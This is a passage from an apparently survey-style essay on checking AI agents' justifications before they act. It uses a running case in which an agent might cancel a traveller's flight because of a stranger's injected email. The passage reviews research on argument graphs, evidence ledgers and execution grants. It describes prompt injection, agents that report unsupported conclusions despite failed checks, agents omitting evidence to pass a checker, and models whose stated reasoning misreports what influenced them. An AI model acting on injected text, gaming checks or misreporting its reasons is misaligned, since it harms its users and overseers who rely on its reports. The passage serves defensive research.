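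This approach lets people correct the reasoning. In one example, reducing the strength of a fallacious argument against the claim from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict from "false" to "true". Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under the DF-QuAD formula, strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's score. A related system, in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), uses the result of the calculation to train both the model that writes arguments and the one that scores them. It can also answer "uncertain", which would suit an agent that can ask Ana.

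### Predicting the outcome of debates

Han and colleagues designed Qnt-Arg, a method for debates. For each speaker, a model reads what that person said and writes an argument from their point of view. In the deeper version, it then writes one more supporting and one more attacking argument per speaker. The model rates each argument and, separately, its link to the claim or argument it addresses. The claim's starting score comes from a decision model, which returns scores for fixed answers instead of writing text.

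They tested it on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six datasets. The questions included whether a reply changed an online poster's mind, which side of a debate gained more audience support, whether the petitioner won at the Supreme Court, and what Wikipedia editors decided about an article.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 74.38 |
| Decision model answers directly | 76.99 |
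| ArgLLM, shallow and deep versions | 65.69 and 64.64 |
| Qnt-Arg, deep version | 78.41 |
| – with a neutral starting score of 0.5 | 74.75 |
| – with one rating for argument and link together | 76.72 |
| – with both changes | 72.37 |
| Language model reads Qnt-Arg's graph and decides | 75.07 |

With both changes, Qnt-Arg uses the same kind of ratings and starting score as the ArgLLM version in the comparison, but still scores almost eight points higher. Most of that difference probably comes from building arguments around real speakers. The formula also helps, since a language model given the same graph, ratings and starting score did worse.

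The starting score matters more than the separate ratings, which is a problem for anyone who wants the answer to rest on reasons. The score is a model's direct opinion of the answer, given without any argument, and is right 76.99% of the time by itself. Adding the arguments raises accuracy by 1.42 percentage points. Where the decision model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), which has several models debate how arguments are related, likewise found that debate helped only when the first prediction was uncertain.

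In Ana's case, the speakers would be Ana, her employer, the airline and the stranger. The graph would include the employer's arguments, which makes the approval rule harder to overlook, but the stranger's would be there too. The model may also add reasons from its own knowledge, so an argument under Ana's name could contain something she never said. The test questions are about what happened, such as who won. Predicting that Ana would be pleased with a cancellation is a different task from showing that she asked for it.

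### Sorting retrieved evidence

For fact-checking, Han and colleagues built a second method, Qlt-Arg, which treats each retrieved passage as an argument. One model marks which passages contradict each other, and another scores their credibility. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and if their scores are equal, neither attacks. The program computes the grounded extension, and a language model then answers after seeing every passage, its score and whether it was accepted.

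One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. The body scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body defeated the headline. The model had answered yes from the passages alone, but correctly answered no when given this information.

The table gives accuracy with ten retrieved passages. The "selective" version uses Qlt-Arg only when the grounded extension rejects at least one passage.

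| Dataset | Language model reads passages | Decision model reads passages | Qlt-Arg always | Qlt-Arg selectively | Questions where every passage survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | 78.23 | 76.27 | 80.33 | 78.40 | 73% |
| AVeriTeC | 78.00 | 80.00 | 77.89 | 80.50 | 82% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 83.00 | 86.00 | 82.00 | 84.00 | 94% |

A different method did best on each dataset. Swapping the two designs didn't help, as Qnt-Arg got 69.51% on CONFACT and Qlt-Arg got 75.39% on the debates. Han and colleagues conclude that the design has to fit the task and acknowledge that the gains are limited. The acceptance labels helped only when combined with the credibility scores. On CONFACT, giving the model the labels alone reduced accuracy to 76.72%, lower than with neither.

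Qlt-Arg could supply a one-way attack from the airline's fare page to the stranger's claim that cancelling is free, which evidence models left to the modeller. But if a well-written email received the same credibility score as the fare page, neither would attack the other and both would be accepted. The final model's answer also doesn't have to match the labels, so the grounded extension doesn't logically entail it.

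### Building and reviewing argument graphs

Studies of how well models recover arguments from text mostly agree that arguments are easier to find than the relations between them. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.91 for extracting arguments from policy texts and 0.73 for detecting relations. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) tested models on televised debates, Reddit threads and a mystery game. Relations were again the main bottleneck, because people often leave them implicit in conversation. Ana's message is an extreme case because it doesn't mention the approval rule it conflicts with.

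Pirozelli and colleagues split the extraction into steps, including one that adds unstated premises. On short arguments from a textbook, their system identified the conclusion 92.5% of the time, and about 81% of the links were right in arguments where it had found at least two of the reference components. On student essays, the F1 score for links was only 0.41 out of 100. The scoring was strict, counting a passage only if it matched the human annotation exactly, but the score was still only 22.88 when the researchers supplied the correct passages. Repeated runs also produced considerably different graphs.

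A second model can review the first one's work. In *CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), a creator model adds detail to human-annotated argument graphs of 402 essays, and a reviewer model returns faulty drafts. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of first drafts and 91.3% within five rounds. The accepted graphs kept 99.1% of the links that human annotators had marked, but only 67.1% of their links matched the annotation. Some of the extra links were sensible, and Bąba and Chudziak judged the changes good in eight of the ten essays they checked by hand. In an agent's justification, though, even a plausible invented link is dangerous, because it may connect a request to an action that nobody asked for.

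The reviewer's approval is also imperfect evidence. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted structural defects in 112 human-annotated graphs. A model found 96% to 100% of each kind of defect, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. It gave different verdicts on identical input for 6.2% of the correct graphs. An ordinary program can catch such defects without these problems, but no program can check exactly whether a graph matches the meaning of a text.

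In the same study, a model never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of permitted values, but 21% of the graphs contained an invalid entry in a field without such a list. A form for recording requests should therefore have required fields for the sender and each presupposition, although a model can still fill them in wrongly.

### Formulas that change the meaning

A formula can be well formed and still misstate its source. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of a theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The proof assistant Lean accepts all three as well formed, but only one is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes it false. The third swaps "there is" and "for every", which makes it trivially true and irrelevant. In a pilot study, 19% of machine-made formalizations of graduate-level mathematics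 had changed the meaning.

*FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for an especially deceptive failure in which the original reasoning is invalid but the model writes a true formula. Suppose the agent's notes read, "The page shows one reservation, so B1 is the only match." A helpful translator might add the premise that the page shows every match. The proof would then succeed and hide the gap in the agent's reasoning.

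Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a way to test a formalization without a known correct one. A model turns a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English and formalizes that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. After attempted repairs, rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed, as measured by a separate language model. But two equivalent formulas can both be wrong. If the first translation limits the employer's rule to fees, the English version will mention only fees, and so will the second formula.

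A correctly extracted rule can still give the wrong result if the system gets the facts of a case wrong. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that turns policy documents into reusable argument graphs. Each argument has a formal condition, and a program removes the arguments that don't apply to the case. In a test on treatments for an aggressive brain tumour, ArgEval correctly captured the conditions that rule out surgery but did not identify a tumour in the thalamus as meeting them. The researchers clarified two definitions and adjusted some argument strengths in response to a single patient's case. Across all 360 invented patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels then rose from 80% to 88%.

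A graph of the employer's policy could fail in the same way, with the 200-euro limit in the right place but 45 wrongly entered as the cost. Correcting the graph once would fix the error for every later trip, but a bad correction would also affect all of those trips.

### The case for involving people

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should reason with people instead of for them. A language model would propose arguments and a solver would evaluate them. Each argument would be linked to the passage it came from, and when a person changed one, the solver would re-evaluate the rest. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system of this kind for ArgLLM.

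The experiments support parts of this proposal. In the debates, applying the formula to a graph gave better results than having a language model use the graph, and the tumour study shows how much one human correction can achieve. But the people who made that correction knew which recommendations were wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether people can easily find mistakes, and whether inspecting arguments takes longer than doing the work alone. For a single flight, Ana might well take longer to check the graph than to cancel B1 herself.

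They also warn that errors accumulate when a system chains several tasks. In Pirozelli and colleagues' results on medical abstracts, the F1 score for links fell from 51.51 when people had marked the components to 20.82 when the system had to find them. It seems more practical to show Ana only the choices that could change the result, such as which booking she means.

### Three errors that a valid derivation hides

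A derivation takes its premises as given, so it can be valid no matter how badly the agent extracted them. Three mistakes would be easy to make in Ana's case.

The first error is to leave out the presupposition, U. The extractor sees one reservation on the screen and writes G, "cancelling B1 is what Ana asked for", as a premise. The rule G → r:C then gives a reason to cancel, and nobody checks U because it never appears. The round-trip test doesn't reveal the error, because G translates into English as "Ana asked for B1 to be cancelled", which translates back into G. Someone would have to compare the formula with Ana's own words and notice that she never named B1.

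The extractor might also treat the stranger's text as Ana's. If the agent puts her message and the email into one prompt and asks for a list of the user's requests, the list may include the hotel. The agent can then derive Ok(H), as in the confused deputy example. Bąba and Chudziak recommend checking that every statement occurs in the source text, but the hotel instruction would pass that check because it is in the email. A pointer to the passage helps only if it also records who wrote the passage. Ordinary software should attach the sender's name to each text before a language model reads any of them.

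Finally, the model may omit an objection. ArgLLM prompts the model for one short attacker per claim. If the model uses the second reservation as that attacker, the approval rule cannot also directly attack "the agent should cancel B1", even in the deeper version. In the five-argument graph, the case for cancelling scored 0.38 under DF-QuAD when Ana had named B1 but nobody had approved the fee. Without the approval rule, the score rises to 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75, and an agent with a threshold of 0.5 cancels the flight.

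## Checking a justification before the action is carried out

If an agent extracts the wrong premises, a check before it acts can still prevent harm. In the usual design, the agent proposes an action with a structured justification. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, compares the justification with fixed rules and recorded evidence, then allows or blocks the action. Proof-carrying authorization checks permissions this way, and newer systems also check facts.

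Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, state the idea as a rule that an agent may make no lasting change without a record. They compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes it possible to find out what went wrong but doesn't fly the plane. A companion implementation enforces the rule, but they leave a full evaluation to later work. Their worked example, a flood rescue, is an illustration, not an experiment.

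### A record for cancelling B1

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify such a record in detail. Suppose the agent has found a colleague's name on B2 and the travel desk has approved the cost. Using their fields, the record for cancelling B1 might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | Ana's message, restated as a structured request to cancel one Lisbon flight |
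| Candidate action | Cancel B1 at a total cost of 215 euros |
| Root policy | The employer's approval rule, with its version number |
| Operational policy | Any further limits, such as no cancellations in the last hour before departure |
| Evidence obligations | Show that only B1 fits, and that the travel desk approved the cost |
| Evidence | The name on B2, the fare page and the approval |
| Context | B1 is active and hasn't left |
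| Time | When the checker decided, and how long the decision lasts |
| Derivation | The steps from these entries to "allow" |

The candidate has to be one complete action. "Cancel the Lisbon flight" doesn't qualify, because the agent could still choose between B1 and B2 after the check. The operational policy may add to the root policy's restrictions but can't remove any, so a travel team can't drop the employer's rule.

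The checker gives each obligation one of five statuses: valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict. It allows the action only if every obligation is valid. If the agent's only evidence about U were the search display and the count of two, the status would be "in conflict", and the checker would block the action without having to determine whether the display or the count is more reliable.

The first entry is the weakest. Wu and colleagues start from a structured request and don't claim that it matches what the person meant, so any error in extracting the request from Ana's words enters the record unchecked.

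### Deciding in advance what will be enough

An agent that wants to finish its task has a motive to lower the standard when a check fails. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, prevent this by fixing the standard first:

1. Before any check, the system fixes one or more *evidence routes* for each conclusion. A route is a set of checks that together are enough.
2. A separate program records the result of every check in a ledger.
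3. It refuses any conclusion that lacks a complete route.
4. It points the agent to checks that could still support a stronger conclusion. If the agent stops early, the program can run those checks itself.

For G, one route could be Ana's message and a colleague's name on B2. Another could be her message, a question mentioning both bookings, and her answer that she meant B1. If the agent opens B2 and reads Ana's own name, the first route is closed, and the program directs the agent to ask her. The agent can't then decide that the search display was good enough.

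Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records about software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength, and the score rewarded the strongest one the records supported. The highest possible average was 59.2.

| Setup | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with tools | 13.0 | 17.9 |
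| Agent also shown the requirements and its own ledger | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| Program refuses unsupported conclusions | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Program also directs the agent | 0.0 | 45.5 |
| Program also finishes the checks | 0.0 | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the rules made it report conclusions more often, and many of those conclusions were wrong. In 67 cases, its ledger contained a failed check on every route to the conclusion it reported. This is good evidence that the rules need to be enforced as well as shown to the agent.

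PRIME's zeros were guaranteed, because the benchmark scored conclusions by the same rules that PRIME enforced, and the benchmark's checks returned the correct values. On 240 other tasks, where a language model had to judge written evidence, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions on 4.6%, about as many as the agent without enforcement (4.2%). Requiring a second judgment to agree with the first lowered PRIME's rate to 0.8%.

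The rules can also be wrong. In another test, a language model wrote the rules from an American regulation on reporting clinical trial results and left out extensions to the deadline. Of the 70 unsupported conclusions about 1,999 trials, 55 involved trials with a filing that can extend the deadline. Someone who entered the employer's 200-euro limit but forgot the exception for approved cancellations would make the same kind of mistake.

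### Letting any observer repeat the check

PRIME relies on one trusted program. If Ana, her employer and the airline don't share one, they need a check that each can repeat. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, have the agent attach a bundle of policy statements to its action. The action is permitted if the bundle meets three conditions:

- Valid: no error follows from the statements taken together.
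- Sourced: the author of each statement really made it.
- Based: the bundle includes an agreement that is in force.

Suppose the parties have agreed that it is an error to cancel a booking costing over 200 euros without the travel desk's approval. The agent's bundle would contain this agreement, Ana's request, the travel desk's approval and the airline's statement of the cost. Any observer who knows which agreements are in force can check the bundle without knowing everything else the parties have said.

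Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that a permitted action stays permitted whatever anyone says later, as long as its agreement remains in force. If the parties replace the agreement, the change affects future actions, but an action that was permitted when the agent took it still counts as good behaviour.

The drawback of this stability is that validity depends only on what is in the bundle, and the agent chooses most of that. If it leaves out the airline's statement of the cost, no error results, and it can cancel B1 without approval. The agreement therefore has to require positive evidence of a low cost or an approval, as the safer access policy did. The travel desk also can't withdraw an approval just by sending another message, because the agent could leave that message out too.

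Esterhuyse and colleagues checked the framework's definitions and theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, built a working version in the programming language Rust, and used it to reproduce scenarios from Brane, a system that processes medical data across several organizations.

### Checking the inference itself

A complete set of evidence doesn't guarantee that the conclusion follows. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) has a language model write its reasoning as a proof in Lean, whose small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step. The proof may use facts that a tool returned during the task, as well as *lifts*, which are rules for inferring claims about the world from stored data. People or programs review the lifts beforehand, and the model can't add its own.

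In Ana's case, the booking tool could confirm that the search displayed one reservation. To derive U from that, the agent would need a lift saying that if the search displays one reservation, only one fits. A careful reviewer would reject that rule, so the proof would fail and the agent would have to abstain or find better evidence. If a careless reviewer approved the rule, the kernel would accept the proof, and Ren's guarantee explicitly does not cover errors of this kind.

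Ren tested the system on 120 numerical questions about tables, with a correct formal version of each question supplied. It answered all 120 correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no proof checking answered 114 correctly. In another test, Ren altered the tables so that they contradicted what the models had learned in training. The checked system always followed the table, but Claude Sonnet with tools alone did so 80–90% of the time. When the models had to write the formal questions themselves, Claude Sonnet mistranslated 3.3% and Claude Opus 1.7%. The kernel can't detect such errors because it doesn't receive the original wording.

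Sometimes the checker shouldn't see all the evidence either. The employer may not want the airline to read its approval records, for example. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes turning a rule into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the rule is met:

- s = t becomes (s − t)².
- "X and Y" becomes the sum of their polynomials.
- "X or Y" becomes the product.
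- A numerical limit becomes 0 if the number is within it and 1 if not.

None of these values can be negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are. Let b be the number of the booking that the agent will cancel, n the number of the one Ana meant, and *a* equal 1 if the travel desk has approved and 0 if it hasn't. Let L be 0 if the cost is at most 200 euros and 1 if it is more. The rule "cancel the booking she meant, and either stay within the limit or have approval" becomes

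(b − n)² + L(a − 1)².

For B1 at 215 euros, b = n and L = 1. Without approval, the result is 0 + 1 = 1, and the rule fails. With approval, the result is 0.

The agent would then attach a short cryptographic proof that the result is zero. With a zero-knowledge proof, the airline could check this without learning the private inputs. The number *a* would still need to be securely linked to a signed approval, because otherwise the agent could set it to 1. Gabbay gives the central mathematics and a plan for applying it to agents, but does not test an agent that uses it. He also points out that a certificate can show that a formal rule was met without showing that it was the right rule.

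### Between approval and execution

A correct decision to allow C may become wrong within minutes. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, limit this risk by making the agent's authority short-lived. Their *justification proof* consists of the proposed change, a snapshot of the relevant facts, the policies applied, an assessment of the risk, and the limits on what the agent may do. Several evaluators judge the same proof. A low-risk change needs three approvals and a high-risk one needs four, from evaluators of different kinds. The system then issues a temporary credential for that change alone, which typically lasts five minutes for a destructive action.

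The evaluators are independent in their judgments but not in their evidence. If the snapshot omits B2, all of them may miss it.

He and Yu ran a prototype on 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud systems. Of these, 2,400 were unsafe, including 650 with out-of-date information and 300 in which the action changed after approval. They warn that even blocking every unsafe request would show only that the prototype enforced its own limits, not that the policy was right.

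Wu and colleagues separate the decision from the authority to act on it. A favourable decision allows the system to issue an *execution grant*, which the agent can use once, for exactly the action in the record. Several changes make the decision behind a grant for B1 unusable:

- The action changes. The agent switches to B2, or the fee rises and the total is now 230 euros.
- Either policy changes, even if the new version treats B1 in the same way.
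- The evidence changes or expires, for example because the approval was good only until noon.
- The context changes, perhaps because the flight has left.
- The request or the decision reaches the end of its period of validity.

A stale decision means that the agent has to submit the action again, not that the action is refused. The agent may well get the same answer. Some of these repeat checks will be pointless, but that seems acceptable for an action that costs 215 euros and can't be undone.

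Checking again just before acting isn't enough if something can change between the second check and the action. Wu and colleagues require the final check, the use of the grant and the action to take effect as a single step. The prototype by He and Yu repeats some checks immediately before the action, which could still leave a small gap. Ana's agent can't close that gap alone, because the booking is on the airline's system. The airline would have to offer a command such as "cancel B1 only if the total is still 215 euros".

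Ana may also change her mind, but she can stop the cancellation only by having the grant revoked before the agent uses it. Wu and colleagues tested these rules in a small program for one type of money transfer. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived together, and exactly one succeeded. They haven't tested the design in a real deployment.

### The reason the agent acted on

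None of these systems establishes the basis condition, that the agent acts *because* of the request. A valid certificate shows only that there was a good reason for C. Suppose Ana's message and the stranger's email arrive together. The agent sets out to cancel B1 because the email mentions Lisbon, finds that it needs a justification, and cites Ana's message. Every entry in the record is true, so the checker allows the action. An agent that cancelled because Ana asked would submit the same record.

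Reading the agent's stated reasoning is of limited help. Chang and Chang summarize several experiments which found that models' explanations can misreport what influenced their answers, and that an answer may stay the same after researchers cut short or corrupt the reasoning that supposedly led to it. They also report that when models trained to reason exploited a hint, they mentioned it in their visible reasoning less than half the time.

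A September 2026 study looks at a different gap, between what a model writes before deciding and how it defends the decision afterwards. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly correct answer. They put both texts through the same test:

1. A judge model identified the main argument scheme in the text and adapted its critical questions to the dilemma.
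2. The tested model answered the questions.
3. Two judge models scored whether the claims in its answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

About 18% of the defences failed on at least one criterion, and two of the nine models accounted for two thirds of those failures. For all eight models whose reasoning the judges could read in some form, the earlier reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the later justification, but the average differences were at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models could also see both texts when defending their reasoning, which gave them an advantage.

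More important for basis, the reasoning and the justification often relied on different arguments. The main argument scheme changed in 21% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their arguments into a form easier to defend briefly.

An auditor should be suspicious of a mismatch such as reasoning that discusses the stranger's email at length and a record that cites only Ana. But some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent labelling, because a single judge model labelled the schemes. A match is also weak evidence that the record is accurate, because the earlier reasoning may itself be wrong about what drove the decision. For some models, outsiders can't make the comparison properly, because GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning in encrypted form,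 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries.

An auditor could learn more by changing the agent's inputs and rerunning the task in a simulation, once without Ana's message and once without the email. If the agent cancels B1 only when her message is present, that is good evidence that it acts on her request. If it also cancels when only the email is present, the runs don't show which text caused the original cancellation, but they do show that Ana's agent follows instructions from strangers.

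### Whether a good reason is enough

Ana could reply, in the spirit of Edmundson's objection, that she had the authority to ask for the cancellation and got what she asked for. Checking every action strengthens her reply. An agent that obeys strangers can then carry out a stranger's instruction only when Ana happens to have asked for the same thing. Otherwise the agent has no request from her to cite, and the checker blocks the action.

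Philosophers of criminal law have a similar dispute about whether people are justified by the reasons that exist or by the reasons they act on. *Justification and Motivation* (Edwards, 2023) discusses someone who kills a colleague to get a promotion and, without knowing it, saves many innocent lives. Saving those lives was a good enough reason for the killing, but it played no part in the killer's thinking. Edwards assumes that nobody can be both justified and culpable. The killer is plainly culpable, so the existence of a reason can't be enough for justification.

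Acting for a good reason may not be enough either. In another of Edwards's cases, a doctor operates to save a patient's life without finding out whether the patient consents, because she thinks consent is irrelevant. The patient does in fact consent. Edwards argues that the doctor is still culpable, and defends the view that a person is justified in an act only if they do it for some reason, that reason is undefeated, and they have reasonable grounds for regarding it as undefeated.

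An agent that cancels B1 because Ana asked, but never looks at B2, resembles the doctor. It acts for the right reason but gets the right flight by luck. A record of checks can reveal the skipped check. Khosravi and Huo also tested their own adaptation of a rival system. It matched PRIME's best score for correct conclusions, but on 11.7% of tasks it reported a conclusion without completing the checks for it. The agent that follows the email resembles the killer, and a record of checks will not reveal its error.

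Edwards's argument depends on culpability, which seems a poor fit for a booking program, since Ana needs to know what her agent will do next time rather than whether to blame it. *Justification as excuse plus* considers a condition closer to that concern. It requires that there be an undefeated reason for the act and that the person would have had an excuse if that reason had been absent. Suppose Ana had never written. An agent deceived by a perfect forgery of her message would have an excuse for cancelling B1, but an agent that cancelled because a stranger mentioned Lisbon would not, even if its certificate in the actual case is valid.

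Ana's reply also fails when her request leaves the agent a choice. Suppose she asks it to move her to any morning flight, and the stranger's email recommends a particular airline. Several flights fit her request, and the agent picks the recommended one because of the email. The certificate for that flight is as valid as a certificate for any of the others, since her request is a good reason to book any of them. The existence of a good reason is enough for Ana only when her request settles what the agent should do and the agent can't act without passing the check.
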